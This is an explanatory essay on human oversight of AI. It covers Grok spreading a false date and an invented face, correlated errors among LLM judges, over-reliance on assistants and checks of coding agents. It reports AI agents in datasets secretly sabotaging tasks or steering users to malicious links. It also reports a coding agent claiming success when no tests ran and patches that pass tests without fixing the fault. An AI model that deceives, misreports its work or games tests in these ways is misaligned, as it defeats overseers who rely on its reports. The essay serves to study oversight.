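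Journalists call this circular sourcing when the repetitions support one another. In October 2025 the US broadcaster MSNBC showed aerial footage of a large "No Kings" protest in Boston, and some X users claimed that it showed the Women's March of January 2017. When others asked Grok, it agreed and cited a Community Note, a correction that X users write and rate, along with multiple fact-checks that did not exist. *Grok inspired Misinformation reveals a premature dependence on “fact Checking AI”*, an article on the debunking site That's Nonsense, found that the note was only a proposal that had not passed X's review and gave no evidence for the date.

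Politicians and influencers then repeated the claim, relying on Grok's answers. Senator Ted Cruz was among those who accused MSNBC of lying, though he later deleted his post. By then, someone looking into the footage could find the same date from users, a note, a chatbot and a senator. None of these sources had any evidence beyond the original rumour, so their agreement added no support for the date.

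Better evidence was easy to find. Reverse image search found no copy from before October 2025, and a clip of the huge 2017 Women's March would almost certainly have been copied earlier. Genuine footage of that march showed the same place with different foliage. Local stations had also filmed the new protest. A false date in a note could not have affected any of this evidence. Grok gave the right year two days later.

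The practical remedy is to find out where each source got its information, trace that information back and count the separate origins. This works for people and documents but less well for chatbots, whose explanations of where their answers came from may be inaccurate. Two chatbots that give no links may both have relied on the same web page.

Sometimes the tool itself creates what people then try to confirm. On 7 January 2026, an agent of US Immigration and Customs Enforcement shot and killed Renee Nicole Good in Minneapolis. He was masked in witnesses' videos, and X users asked Grok to "unmask" him. The AI Incident Database's *インシデント 1334* (2026) records that Grok produced an invented face, which spread with the false name "Steve Grove". At least two unrelated men were harassed as a result.

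The video held no information about what the mask covered, so Grok could only invent a plausible nose and mouth. Anyone who then searched for a matching photograph would probably have found one, since many men look roughly like any invented face. Even an exact match would not have been evidence of who the agent was.

### AI judges that share mistakes

Developers often use a language model, called an LLM judge, to grade another model's answers. To guard against one judge's quirks, they may use several from different companies and take a majority vote. This assumes that different companies' models make different mistakes.

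In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) checked that assumption using hundreds of models' recorded answers to multiple-choice questions. For each pair of models, they took the questions both got wrong and measured how often the two chose the same wrong answer. On one leaderboard, with 71 models, pairs agreed 60% of the time, while random choice among the three wrong options would give 33%. On another, with 349 models, they agreed 42% of the time, against about 13% by chance. Models from the same company shared more errors, but so did more accurate models, even when different companies made them. One Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer more than 99.8% of the time when both were wrong, and the researchers knew of no public connection between them.

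If a judge would make the same mistake as the model it grades, it marks the mistake as correct. It also marks down right answers to questions it would get wrong itself. Kim and colleagues found that judges therefore scored weaker models too high, especially models related to the judge, and stronger models too low.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measured the favouritism directly. Their measure of similarity compares how often two models agree (c_obs) with how often independent models of the same accuracy would agree (c_exp):

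similarity = (c_obs − c_exp) / (1 − c_exp).

A score of 0 means no more agreement than expected under independence, and 1 means complete agreement. Nine judges then graded the written answers of 39 models to difficult questions, without an answer key. Judges gave higher marks to models more similar to themselves, with an average correlation of 0.84. The higher marks were partly deserved, since the similar models were often better. After the team controlled for accuracy, the correlation was between 0.35 and 0.65, depending on the judge.

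The judge Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of the answers from its small relative Qwen2.5-7B as correct, and 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B, a model from another company. But on a multiple-choice version with known answers, the small Qwen model scored 41% and Llama 51%. In a separate analysis of 130 models, Goel and colleagues found that more capable models made more similar mistakes, even among models from different developers.

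A panel of such judges is smaller than it looks. If *k* judges have an average error correlation ρ, a standard formula from survey statistics gives the number of independent judges that would carry the same information:

effective judges = k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ).

In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) tested nine models from seven families, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The models had to decide whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.39, which makes the nine judges equivalent to about 2.2 independent ones. Adding more judges with the same correlation could never raise that number above 2.6. When all nine agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, whereas equally accurate independent judges would almost never all be wrong together. Asking the models to reason step by step raised the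 correlation slightly.

Choosing judges from different companies barely helped. The three most similar pairs of judges in Kohli's panel each combined models from different companies, and Claude and Gemini were the most similar. Avoiding a judge from the same family as the model under test is therefore sensible, but it leaves most of the problem unsolved.

Newer models seem to be even more alike. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, asked AI judges which of two responses was better. Ten judges built from five small open-weight models had an error correlation of 0.21, which made them equivalent to about 3.5 independent judges. GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were much more accurate, at 91% to 93%, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56. With that correlation, when one of them is wrong, a given second one is also wrong about 60% of the time, compared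 with about 8% for independent judges of the same accuracy.

Some of that 0.56 may come from errors in the answer key. If the key is wrong about an item, every good judge appears to make the same mistake. Three independent judges, each truly wrong 5% of the time, would show an error correlation of about 0.33 if 3% of the key's answers were wrong. Hossain and colleagues found that random errors in the key hardly changed their result for the small models, but those models make so many real mistakes that a few wrongly counted ones make little difference. Kohli's key has a related weakness, since it was the majority opinion of 100 people about sentences on which people often disagree. On the items where at least 80% of them agreed, the nine judges were still worth only 2.7 independent judges.

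Models also share mistakes on questions with less debatable answers. In the legal benchmark *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. For 98.4% of questions, at least one of the 15 was right.

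### What a partly independent opinion adds

A second opinion doesn't have to be fully independent to be useful, and the example of the two detectors shows how useful it can be. If their errors have correlation ρ on both fake and real pictures, both detectors flag 0.81 + 0.09ρ of the fakes and 0.04 + 0.16ρ of the real pictures. The table gives the probability that a picture is fake after two flags. As before, that probability is 10% before any flags and 33% after one. The correlations come from judges of text and serve only to show realistic values.

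| Error correlation | Where it comes from | Suspicion after two flags |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Full independence | 69% |
| 0.07 | A leading model and a small open-weight one (Hossain and colleagues) | 64% |
| 0.21 | Small open-weight judges (Hossain and colleagues) | 56% |
| 0.39 | Nine judges from seven families (Kohli) | 48% |
| 0.56 | GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 (Hossain and colleagues) | 42% |
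| 1 | A copy of the first detector | 33% |

At a correlation of 0.56, the second flag adds nine percentage points, a quarter of what an independent flag would add. That may well be worth having when another model's verdict costs a few cents. But a user who sees models from two famous brands agree may treat the result as 69% when it should be 42%.

As the correlation rises, disagreement loses much less of its value than agreement does. Under the same assumptions, if the second detector does not flag the picture, the suspicion drops from 33% to about 6% at every correlation below 1. A higher correlation only makes disagreement less frequent. An independent second detector would not flag 57% of the pictures that the first had flagged, while one with a correlation of 0.56 would not flag 25% of them. An overseer with two similar assistants should therefore discount their agreement heavily but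 follow up nearly every disagreement.

A weaker judge can help because it makes different mistakes. When Hossain and colleagues added five small judges to six leading ones, the panel's effective size doubled from 1.9 to 3.8, and its majority vote improved from 90.0% to 91.5% correct. But a panel of just GPT, Claude and Grok reached 93.3% on the same items. The small judges were right only about two-thirds of the time, so the row for a correlation of 0.07 overstates their value, because it assumes two equally good detectors. On a second dataset, where the leading models were much less accurate, the mixed panel did best.

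A vote can even be worse than one opinion. On each dataset, Kohli's best single judge beat the whole panel or came within a fraction of a percentage point of it, because weaker judges that made the same errors outvoted it. To rely on that judge alone, an overseer first has to identify it with a test that has known answers.

When models disagree, examining their reasoning may work better than counting votes. *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that finds the step at which several models' reasoning splits and has another model compare the evidence for each branch. The researchers also trained that model not to favour a branch because it was popular. On school mathematics problems where the majority was wrong and a minority was right, the system recovered the right answer 65% of the time, while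 a majority vote would always fail. Over all problems, the gain was about three percentage points, in tests with small models.

This method can't catch a mistake that every model makes. *JuryProbe* (2026) addresses that case for panels that check facts from memory. It estimates the risk that the judges share a blind spot for a certain kind of false claim and, when the risk is high, has the panel's approved claims checked against sources. Detroit's rules similarly treat agreement between a face match and a lineup as a cue to look for other evidence when both could be wrong for the same reason.

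## When people trust an assistant too much or too little

An assistant's error rates determine how much weight its answers deserve, but people may give them more or less weight than that. People over-rely on an assistant when its wrong answer leads them to judge worse than they would have alone, and under-rely on it when they stay wrong even though it was right.

Researchers measure too much and too little trust by separating the items the assistant gets right from those it gets wrong, then comparing people who have the assistant with people who don't on each set. The comparison group matters because items that are hard for an AI system are often hard for people too. Jain and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested this on sentences their AI rater was unsure about. People working without help were right about 71.3% of the sentences the AI judged correctly but only 61.5% of those it misjudged.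 So if people with the assistant are also right about 61.5% of the sentences it misjudges, it hasn't made them less accurate on those sentences.

Average accuracy can hide both problems. If the assistant is right on a share q of the items, then

change in average accuracy = q × (change where it is right) + (1 − q) × (change where it is wrong).

One version of the DeepMind assistant showed raters its evidence, reasoning and verdicts. Their average accuracy rose only from 67.3% to 69.8%, a difference small enough to be chance, because the assistant's large good and bad effects nearly cancelled out. Where the assistant was right, raters' accuracy rose from 71.3% to 86%. The averages imply that their accuracy fell from 61.5% to about 45% where it was wrong.

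### Other measures of reliance

*Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) reviews the other measures in use. The simplest is how often people's final answers agree with the AI's, but this also counts people who would have given the same answer anyway. *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* (Agudo, Liberal and colleagues, 2024) cites an example from Catalonia, where officials use software called RisCanvi to estimate whether prisoners will reoffend. The officials disagree with it only 3.2% of the time, although only 18% of the prisoners it rates as high-risk go on to reoffend. They may well be approving its ratings without properly checking them, but these figures can't confirm that, because the 3.2% covers all the ratings, the 18% covers only the high-risk ones, and nobody recorded what the officials would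 have decided without the software.

Researchers can get closer by asking for an answer before and after the advice. They can then count how often people switch to the AI's answer or, for numerical estimates, calculate the weight of advice:

weight of advice = (final answer − first answer) / (advice − first answer).

Someone who guesses 40, sees the AI's estimate of 60 and settles on 50 has given the advice a weight of 0.5. Neither measure shows whether changing the answer was a good idea, which depends on whether the advice was right.

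All these measures suit an assistant that gives one answer to one question. Ibrahim and colleagues point out that a chatbot can give a partly correct answer and can influence a user over many turns of conversation. A reviewer might reject a chatbot's conclusion about some code yet accept its account of what the code does. If that account is wrong, a count of accepted conclusions will miss the over-reliance.

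Asking people about their habits can't replace measuring what they do. *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes* (Kelley, Feldmann and colleagues, 2026) reports a May 2025 survey of 1,503 US adults. About three-quarters of those who answered a question about checking AI output said they did so at least some of the time. Even if they were telling the truth, they may not have checked when the output was wrong.

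### Sending the doubtful sentences to people

On the 1,918 sentences, Jain and colleagues' AI rater scored 87.7%, compared with 75.1% for individual raters, so having people review every sentence would probably make the results worse. The team instead looked for sentences on which people were likely to do better than the AI.

They used the AI's confidence to find them. The AI rated each sentence 50 times, and a program discarded outputs in the wrong format, leaving about 33 on average. The most common verdict became the AI's rating, and the share of outputs that agreed with it became the confidence score. Because there were only two possible verdicts, the score ran from 0.5, an even split, to 1. A score of 0.9 meant roughly a 90% chance of being right. The method depends on this match between confidence and accuracy, which is unusual for a language model.

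The team kept the AI's rating wherever confidence was above 0.62 and used the majority vote of the human raters for the other 280 sentences. On those 280, the AI was right 60.5% of the time and the human majority 71.3%. (It is a coincidence that individual raters also scored 71.3% on the sentences the AI judged correctly.) The overall gain follows from these figures:

gain = share sent to people × (people's accuracy − AI's accuracy on those items).

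People beat the AI by 10.8 percentage points on the 280 sentences, which are 14.6% of the total, so overall accuracy rises by about 1.6 points, from 87.7% to 89.3%. In a later run, raters saw evidence that the AI had gathered, and their majority vote on the same sentences was right 84.5% of the time, 24 points better than the AI. That raises overall accuracy by about 3.5 points from 87.7%, which matches the reported 91.3%, allowing for rounding.

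Even a large improvement on the doubtful sentences has a limited effect on the total, because the AI still decides the other 1,638 alone. It gets about 92% of those right, which leaves roughly 125 mistakes that no person sees. These are the AI's confident errors, which an overseer might most want to catch.

The team also chose the 0.62 threshold by looking at results on the same sentences, which tends to inflate the measured gain. But a range of thresholds below 0.74 beat the AI alone, so the gain doesn't depend on choosing exactly 0.62.

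### What to show the raters

The team found sentences on which people beat the AI, then asked whether the AI could still help people with those sentences. They ran ten experiments with separate groups of about 72 raters. One group worked alone, and each of the others saw a different part of the assistant's output. Every display came with warnings that it could be misleading.

| What raters saw | Average accuracy | Where the AI was right | Where the AI was wrong |
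|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing from the assistant | 67.3% | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results | 68.7% | No clear change | No clear change |
| Search results and selected evidence | 73.3% | 79.3% | 64.0% |
| Evidence, reasoning and verdicts | 69.8% | 86% | About 45% (implied by the averages) |
| Two opposing arguments | 64.9% | No clear change | No clear change |

The selected evidence was a numbered list of quotations, usually a couple of sentences each, with links. Software had confirmed that each quotation came from the linked page. Raters who saw this list without the AI's reasoning or verdict did better where the AI was right and no worse where it was wrong.

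The display with reasoning and verdicts helped raters more when the AI was right, but it misled them when the AI was wrong. Its effect resembles lowering a detector's threshold, since raters became more willing to accept whatever the AI had concluded. Seeing only the quoted evidence seems to have made raters better at telling right from wrong, so they gained on one group of sentences without losing on the other. The AI may have found useful quotations even where it drew the wrong conclusion, and raters who didn't see that conclusion could draw a better one.

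When the AI was wrong, raters who saw its verdict and confidence score, but no evidence, still did worse than unassisted raters. The team also offered some groups a bonus equal to their hourly pay for reaching 80% accuracy. Those who saw the AI's reasoning and verdicts still over-relied on them, so a lack of effort doesn't fully explain the problem.

In the opposing-arguments display, a simple form of debate, raters read one argument that the sentence was accurate and another that it was inaccurate. Raters did not over-rely on these arguments, but possibly only because they ignored them. The display had twice as much text as any other, and nobody had trained the model to argue both sides.

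The result for the evidence display is less secure than the table suggests. The improvement in average accuracy had a p-value of 0.023, meaning that if the display made no difference, a gain at least that large would arise by chance about 2% of the time. That is decent support from one comparison, but weaker when it is the best of nine. The finding of no harm rests on only about 110 sentences that the AI misjudged. Raters who saw the evidence also spent considerably longer on each sentence than those who worked alone.

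### What practice changed

Jain and colleagues later repeated the work with the same pool of raters, who by then had more experience. Without help, individual raters now judged 82.7% of all 1,918 sentences correctly, up from 75.1%. On the 280 doubtful sentences they scored 74.1%, and showing them evidence no longer made a clear difference. The fullest display, with reasoning, verdicts and confidence scores, lowered their accuracy to 70.0%.

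This casts doubt on how much of the 91.3% came from the evidence. The team had opened that run to everyone who had taken part before, so its raters were more practised than those behind the 89.3%. When practised raters later judged the doubtful sentences without help, the combined accuracy was 90.3%, and with evidence it was 90.5%. The number of ratings per sentence differed between the runs, so the figures aren't strictly comparable, but practice may account for a good part of the apparent improvement from the evidence.

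After people had practiced, sending them doubtful sentences still worked. The choice of what to show them mattered less, except that showing them everything was now harmful. A team that tests an assistant on new recruits may therefore choose a display that hinders those same people a few months later.

### A wider set of tasks

In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) tried the same approach on 1,886 items from nine datasets. These included fact-finding, long reading passages, graduate-level science, logic puzzles, and conversations or agent records in which an AI might be deceiving someone. Rishub Jain led both studies. The AI was OpenAI's GPT-5-mini, and the people were again recruited from an online platform.

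The team dropped one dataset on which the AI was almost always right and used part of the rest to set the thresholds. On the remaining 952 test items, the AI was right 68.9% of the time and a majority vote of people was right 49.9% of the time. The best method of dividing the items between the AI and people reached 69.3%, which is 0.4 points, or about four items, better than the AI alone. The study was far too small to distinguish that gain from zero.

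| | AI right | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|
| People right | 390 items (41.0%) | 85 items (8.9%) |
| People wrong | 266 items (27.9%) | 211 items (22.2%) |

People could improve on the AI only on the 85 items that they got right and it got wrong. Sending people exactly those items would have produced 77.8% accuracy, but the system sent them only nine of the 85.

The AI's confidence was the wrong signal for finding the questions that only people got right. Its average confidence was 0.77 on questions that only the AI got right, 0.65 on those that only people got right, and 0.52 on those that everyone got wrong. Low confidence therefore mainly indicated questions that everyone got wrong. Even the best confidence threshold, chosen using the test answers, would have reached only 69.5%.

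On the deception datasets, the AI's confidence scores didn't help the team tell its right answers from its wrong ones. The usual measure is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher confidence score than a randomly chosen wrong one. A useless score gives 50%, and every method the team tried gave about 50%. Recalibrating the scores can't fix this, because the AI was just as confident in its wrong answers as in its right ones.

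Xu and colleagues see deception as a promising area for people, since it supplied 28 of the 85 items that only people got right. Half of those 28 came from SHADE-Arena, a set of records in which an AI agent may be secretly sabotaging its task. Raters had only to say whether the agent's behaviour was suspicious, so random guessing would be right about half the time. The AI was wrong on 27 of the 64 test records, and people were right on 14 of those, where guessing would have got 13 or 14. Because people were also right on only 42.2% of the SHADE-Arena records overall, those 14 are poor evidence that people are good at spotting sabotage.

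The evidence is a little better for Hidden Agenda, a set of conversations in which an AI may be pursuing a concealed goal. People were right 83.3% of the time and the AI 81.7%, and they seemed to notice different things. People caught an assistant steering a researcher towards giving away an email address, while the AI caught suspicious links presented as educational resources. This difference could become a rule for dividing the work, but the evidence for it comes from a handful of conversations.

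### Suggested answers and smaller questions

Xu and colleagues also tried two ways of helping people with the items the AI was least confident about. In one, people saw the AI's two most likely answers with a short explanation of each. Individual accuracy on 122 test items rose from 28.4% to 38.3%, about the same as the AI's 37.7%. Accuracy rose by 17.4 points on items the AI got right and by 5.3 points on items it got wrong, though the smaller gain could easily be chance.

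The team calls this over-reliance, partly because people adopted the AI's suggestion 61% of the time when it was wrong. Under the accuracy-based definition, it wasn't over-reliance, since people did no worse on those items than they had alone. Many would have been wrong anyway, and the suggestions replaced one wrong answer with another.

The average may still not show some harm. The team found 15 items where neither suggestion was right, and where most unassisted people answered correctly but most people who saw the suggestions did not. Some were tedious puzzles, where accepting a suggested answer is a tempting way to avoid the work. Each item received only a few answers, so some of these 15 reversals were probably due to chance.

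The other method split each item into smaller questions, about nine on average. The AI answered the ones it was confident about, people answered the others, and the AI combined the results. On one set of factual questions that required several searches, accuracy rose from 45% to 55%. On the graduate-level science questions, it fell from 50% to 8%. Both results come from 20 items or fewer.

Splitting the task hurt accuracy on the deception datasets, where all 17 items came out wrong. In one conversation, an AI tutor tried to get a user to click a malicious link while giving gardening advice. GPT-5-mini divided the item into ten questions about topics such as weeds, ground cover and keeping cats away, but none about whether the tutor was behaving suspiciously. People can't correct an error if the assistant never asks them the relevant question, however carefully they answer the others.

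The obvious remedy for this failure is to require a question about the assistant's conduct every time. That may not be enough, because deception may be visible only in how several harmless-looking steps fit together.

### Why the two studies differ

The two results conflict less than the headline figures suggest. On a set of factual questions that people could research online, the dataset closest to Jain and colleagues' task, Xu and colleagues' system improved on the AI by 1.7 points, close to DeepMind's first gain of 1.6. The 1.7-point gain amounts to three questions out of 180, so the close match is partly luck, but it suggests that the kind of task matters a great deal.

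Dividing the work between people and an AI helps only if people are more accurate than the AI on the items they receive. In the DeepMind study, they were more accurate by almost 11 points. In Xu and colleagues' study, the majority vote of human raters was right on 35.2% of the items where the AI was least confident, compared with 37.7% for the AI. An untrained rater can often settle a doubtful factual claim with a search engine, but searching helps much less with organic chemistry.

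The answer format also matters. DeepMind's raters chose between accurate and inaccurate, so rejecting a wrong verdict always gave them the right one. On a four-option or open-ended question, a person can see that the AI is wrong and still not know the answer. Xu and colleagues also set their thresholds on separate items, which is the stricter test.

Neither study fully reflects oversight today. DeepMind's assistant was a version of Gemini 1.5 Pro, checking answers from late 2023 and early 2024, and GPT-5-mini is far behind the best current models. The raters were not experts, and Xu and colleagues let their "unassisted" group consult other AI tools, as long as they didn't rely on them exclusively. With better models, such raters could probably help on fewer items. Experts might be able to help on more, particularly in the sciences.

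### Reviewing default judgments

A study of court work had a more encouraging result. A default judgment is a ruling in favour of the party that sued because the other side never responded. In Los Angeles, defendants respond in only 6% of debt collection cases, so court staff are often the only people who might notice a defective claim, and they have about four minutes per case. In *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments*, Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues (2026) audited 188 cases in which the court had ruled for the company collecting the debt, and found that 4% had defects serious enough that the court should have refused the judgment.

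They then built an assistant that checks each case against seven legal requirements, such as proof of who owns the debt. The language model GPT-4.1 extracts relevant quotations and tables. Ordinary software then searches the court documents for each one and discards any it can't find. The model uses what remains to write a recommendation and a short explanation. Reviewers can click a citation to see the passage highlighted on the original page.

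The team randomly assigned 66 law students to review cases with or without the assistant. Students with the assistant judged 5.3 percentage points more of the requirements correctly and worked 25.9% faster. On average, they also did slightly better than the assistant alone, though that difference may be due to chance.

About 100 of the assistant's roughly 1,400 recommendations were wrong, and students caught most of these errors. But students without the assistant judged slightly more of the same items correctly. That still counts as over-reliance by the definition used here, and it appeared across several requirements. The over-reliance did little harm because the assistant was right about 93% of the time.

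The court assistant's high accuracy explains part of the contrast with the DeepMind study, where raters saw a similar mixture of evidence, reasoning and verdicts. On the doubtful sentences, seeing this mixture raised raters' accuracy by about 15 points when the AI was right and lowered it by about 16 when the AI was wrong, so it could help on average only if the AI was right more than about 53% of the time. DeepMind's AI was right on 60.5% of these sentences, so the average benefit was small. These were the sentences the AI found hardest, whereas the court assistant worked on ordinary cases.

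It doesn't explain why students caught most of the mistakes. They had several advantages that could account for this:

- The answer to each question lay in a case file of about 55 pages, so students could check a citation without wondering what the rest of the web might contain.
- A checklist broke the review into specific requirements, and students had to decide on each one.
- They had 80 minutes of training, which included practice on acceptable and unacceptable cases.
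- They had ten minutes per case, more than twice what court staff have.

Both groups of students had the same training, checklist and time limit, so the experiment can't show how much each of these contributed. Verified quotations alone are unlikely to explain the result, because DeepMind's raters had those too. The speed is easier to explain. Finding the date of a last payment in a long file takes much longer than confirming it on a highlighted page, and the largest time savings were on requirements that involved this kind of search.

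Few of the cases had defects, which limits what the study can show about the errors that matter most. For example, only six evaluations in each group involved a break in the proof of ownership, and students caught half of them with or without the assistant. The session also lasted four hours, too short to show whether clerks stop opening the citations after finding the assistant right for months. The team is planning a year-long study at the court that could show whether this happens.

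### Evidence without a verdict

DeepMind's best display for new raters, which showed the AI's quotations without its conclusion, fits the investigators' rule that a lead is not evidence. It also looks a lot like what the fact-checkers in Warren and colleagues' study wanted from their tools. The experiment gives some support to this preference, because the same AI was more useful, on average, when raters saw only its quotations.

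This result doesn't show that the investigators' habit works for overseers. The raters weren't following a rule about leads, and they had no verdict to resist because they never saw one. An investigator who asks a chatbot about a photograph usually gets a verdict. The benefit also disappeared as the raters gained practice, which investigators already have. The court study is further contrary evidence, since its students improved even though they saw every verdict.

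The students and the successful DeepMind raters both had something they could check and a reason to check it. Hiding the verdict is one way to encourage checking, but the assistant still controls which evidence people see. Neither team tested an assistant that picks accurate quotations to support a false conclusion. Unlike a rater who reads only the list provided, an investigator would look for sources that the tool had left out.

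### Answering before seeing the AI's answer

Another way to limit over-reliance is to make people commit to their own answer before they see the assistant's. Psychologists call this kind of step a cognitive forcing function because it makes people think a problem through when they might otherwise accept the first plausible answer. It also counters anchoring, people's tendency to start from the first figure or opinion they see and adjust too little.

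Agudo and colleagues used mock criminal cases to test whether the timing of an AI system's advice affects people's judgments. In their first experiment, 150 people in Spain read witness statements about three defendants and judged whether each was guilty. Some saw an assessment from a fictitious AI system before judging, and others saw it only afterwards. In the third case, the assessment contradicted the witness statements, and people judged less accurately when they saw it first. This is good evidence that early advice can mislead people, but the advantage of judging first is partly automatic, since an assessment that people haven't seen yet can't affect them. The result is weaker evidence about whether people would stand by their answer after seeing the assessment.

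Agudo and colleagues also describe an earlier experiment by Buçinca and colleagues, who asked people to pick out the ingredient with the most carbohydrates in a dish. Those who answered before seeing the AI's answer did better when the AI was wrong, although they still sometimes relied on it too much. People tend to dislike such steps. According to *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026), stricter versions have improved decisions but reduced usability.

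The larger problem is that people then stick to their own wrong answers. *To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (2025) describes a test in which clinicians made urgent treatment decisions about fictional patients, often before the AI's recommendation appeared. In 29 instances, a clinician had already chosen correctly and didn't change the answer when a wrong recommendation appeared. But in 51 instances, a clinician had chosen wrongly before a correct recommendation appeared. The clinicians decided when to answer, so the study didn't test a rule requiring them to answer first.

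In *Beyond AI advice*, Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026) measured the same trade-off in ten datasets with over 41,000 human decisions, on tasks from diagnosing skin cancer to spotting deepfakes. People whose own judgement was right kept their answer 80% of the time when the AI disagreed, but those whose judgement was wrong adopted the AI's correct answer only 34% of the time.

In about 21 of every 100 cases, the AI was right and the person was wrong. People accepted the AI's correction in about seven of these cases and missed it in the other 14. In about 13 of every 100 cases, the person was right and the AI was wrong, and people gave up their right answer in about three of them. Under-reliance therefore led to roughly five times as many wrong answers as over-reliance did. Anyone who looked only for over-reliance would have thought these people were using the AI well.

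Berger and colleagues propose having one person and the AI judge each case separately. If they disagree, a second person decides without seeing the AI's answer, so nobody has to respond to the AI's advice. The team estimated how well this would work by recombining judgements that people had already made without AI. On average, it was 4.45 points more accurate than giving people advice. It would have needed the second person in 22% to 49% of cases, depending on the dataset.

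But where the AI was wrong, the scheme was 11.9 points less accurate than giving people advice. A fresh judge rejected the AI's wrong answer only 47% of the time, compared with 80% for people defending an answer they had already reached. Average accuracy still rose because the AI was right in 77% of cases. A clinic that wants the most correct diagnoses might reasonably accept that trade-off, but it is a poor one for an overseer whose main job is to catch the AI's mistakes, especially if a missed mistake does much more harm than a false alarm.

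Answering first also takes time. The students who reviewed court cases were faster because they could go straight to the relevant page, and they would have lost most of that advantage if they had needed to search the file themselves first. When the work is beyond the reviewer's ability, a first answer may be little better than a guess, and giving it could make the reviewer less willing to accept a good correction.

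Reviewers can instead give a first answer, before seeing the assistant's, on only a random sample of items. Most of the work stays as fast as before, and the sampled answers show how accurate the reviewers are without help. Once someone establishes the correct answers for those items, the organisation can measure over-reliance and under-reliance among its staff, and repeat the measurement as they gain experience or the assistant changes.

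## What counts as a check

Reviewers can spend a long time checking an AI system's work and still miss a mistake, because many checks give the same result whether or not the mistake is there. A check is diagnostic if its result would depend on whether the suspected error is present. A reviewer can test this by supposing that the work is wrong and asking what the check would then show.

The picture of the Kut shopping centre that WITNESS staff edited is an example from image verification. Gemini cited the shadows and street activity as support for the false October 2025 stamp, but these would have looked much the same on an October morning in any other year, so they could not expose a false year. The intact building could expose it, because the shopping centre was a burned-out ruin by October 2025.

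By Bayes' rule, a pass multiplies the odds of an error by P(pass, given an error) / P(pass, given no error). Suppose one in five patches (changes meant to repair a program) is faulty, and sound patches always pass the tests. If faulty patches also pass 90% of the time, a pass lowers the chance of a fault only from 20% to about 18%. If faulty patches pass 10% of the time, a pass lowers it to about 2%, but the reviewer sees the same green tick in both cases.

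A check can also detect one kind of error but not another. For example, the matching gates in the Evin prison clip ruled out a different prison but not a fake video.

### A test that passed for the wrong reason

Programs often collect their output and send it in batches, and a command called "flush" immediately sends whatever is waiting. In Django, a framework for building websites, one kind of output object ignored this command. In *When Passing Checks Do Not Establish Completion*, Gao (2026) had agents running on two small open-weight models try to fix the fault and compared their repairs.

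Django's test for this fault writes some text, calls flush, writes more text, and then checks whether any flush reached the underlying output. Devstral Small 2 repaired the flush command, and its patch passed. Qwen3-Coder left the command broken and made every write trigger a flush, but its patch also passed because the two writes produced flushes that satisfied the test. Gao then wrote a stricter check, which clears the record of earlier flushes just before calling the command. Devstral's patch passed this check and Qwen's failed. Qwen's patch also introduced a crash with any output that accepts writes but has no flush command.

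The original test failed on the unrepaired code, so it could distinguish a patch that did something from no patch, but not the right repair from the wrong one. With the official repair in place, the test also passed even after Gao removed the call to flush and kept the writes from going through the repaired object, apparently because Python flushed the object while discarding it.

Sometimes a test never runs. In another Django repair, the agents' edits broke a function that the test software needed to start. None of the requested tests ran, but the agent in one of the four attempts still claimed success.

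Those examples don't show how often such things happen. Bai, Waseem and colleagues (2026), in *When Passing Tests Hides Vulnerabilities*, looked for a related failure in 1,030 runs of seven agent systems on security tasks, all using an older model, GPT-4o-mini. They confirmed 170 patches that passed the available tests but still contained a security hole. In one task, the agent had to stop attackers from slipping commands into a program through its input. It limited the input's length and renamed some variables, but kept the dangerous call. The tests used only harmless input, so they couldn't distinguish this patch from a real repair.

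Some of the seven systems included an AI reviewer that didn't stop these failures. These failures don't show how good the reviewers were, because the 170 patches are by definition the ones that got through. The count is also incomplete, because the team reviewed by hand only the patches that an automated screen had flagged and would have missed any that the screen missed.

### Where people's checking broke down

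People who oversee coding agents often do more than glance at the test results, and they still miss silent errors. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave 36 people six short Python tasks each and a coding agent to write the code. Two of the agent's solutions were correct. Two had a defect that made the supplied tests fail, with a comment explaining the problem. The other two had a silent defect, which the supplied tests did not catch. Participants knew that these tests covered only basic functions. Before handing in the code, they could read and edit it, run it on their own examples and question the agent.

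People fixed 28 of the 71 silent defects for which the team had a result, or 39%. In 34 of the 43 misses (79%), they rated their confidence in the solution at 4 or 5 out of 5. In the first round of tasks, average confidence was only slightly higher after a fix (4.30) than after a miss (4.12).

People spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they caught the defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it. Some of the extra time must have gone into fixing the defect, so these figures don't show how much longer they spent looking. Typing speed and the amount of cursor movement did not distinguish the successes from the misses, but people who fixed a defect spent 62% of the task not typing, compared with 43% for those who missed it. A manager would therefore learn very little about how well people were reviewing from their visible activity.

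Ratings of thoroughness were somewhat more informative than ratings of confidence. Sixteen people fixed one silent defect and missed the other, and on average they rated themselves 0.93 points more thorough on the one they fixed. But they gave these ratings afterwards, so finding the bug may have made them feel more thorough.

Dissanayake and colleagues traced how far people's checking got in each of the 71 tasks:

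| How far the checking got | Tasks |
|---|---|
| Ran only the supplied tests | 6 |
| Checked in general terms, for example by rerunning the supplied example | 23 |
| Tested a specific risk, but an unrelated one | 5 |
| Produced evidence of the defect and misread it | 5 |
| Recognised the defect but did not fix it | 4 |
| Fixed it after a targeted check | 26 |
| Fixed it by another route | 2 |

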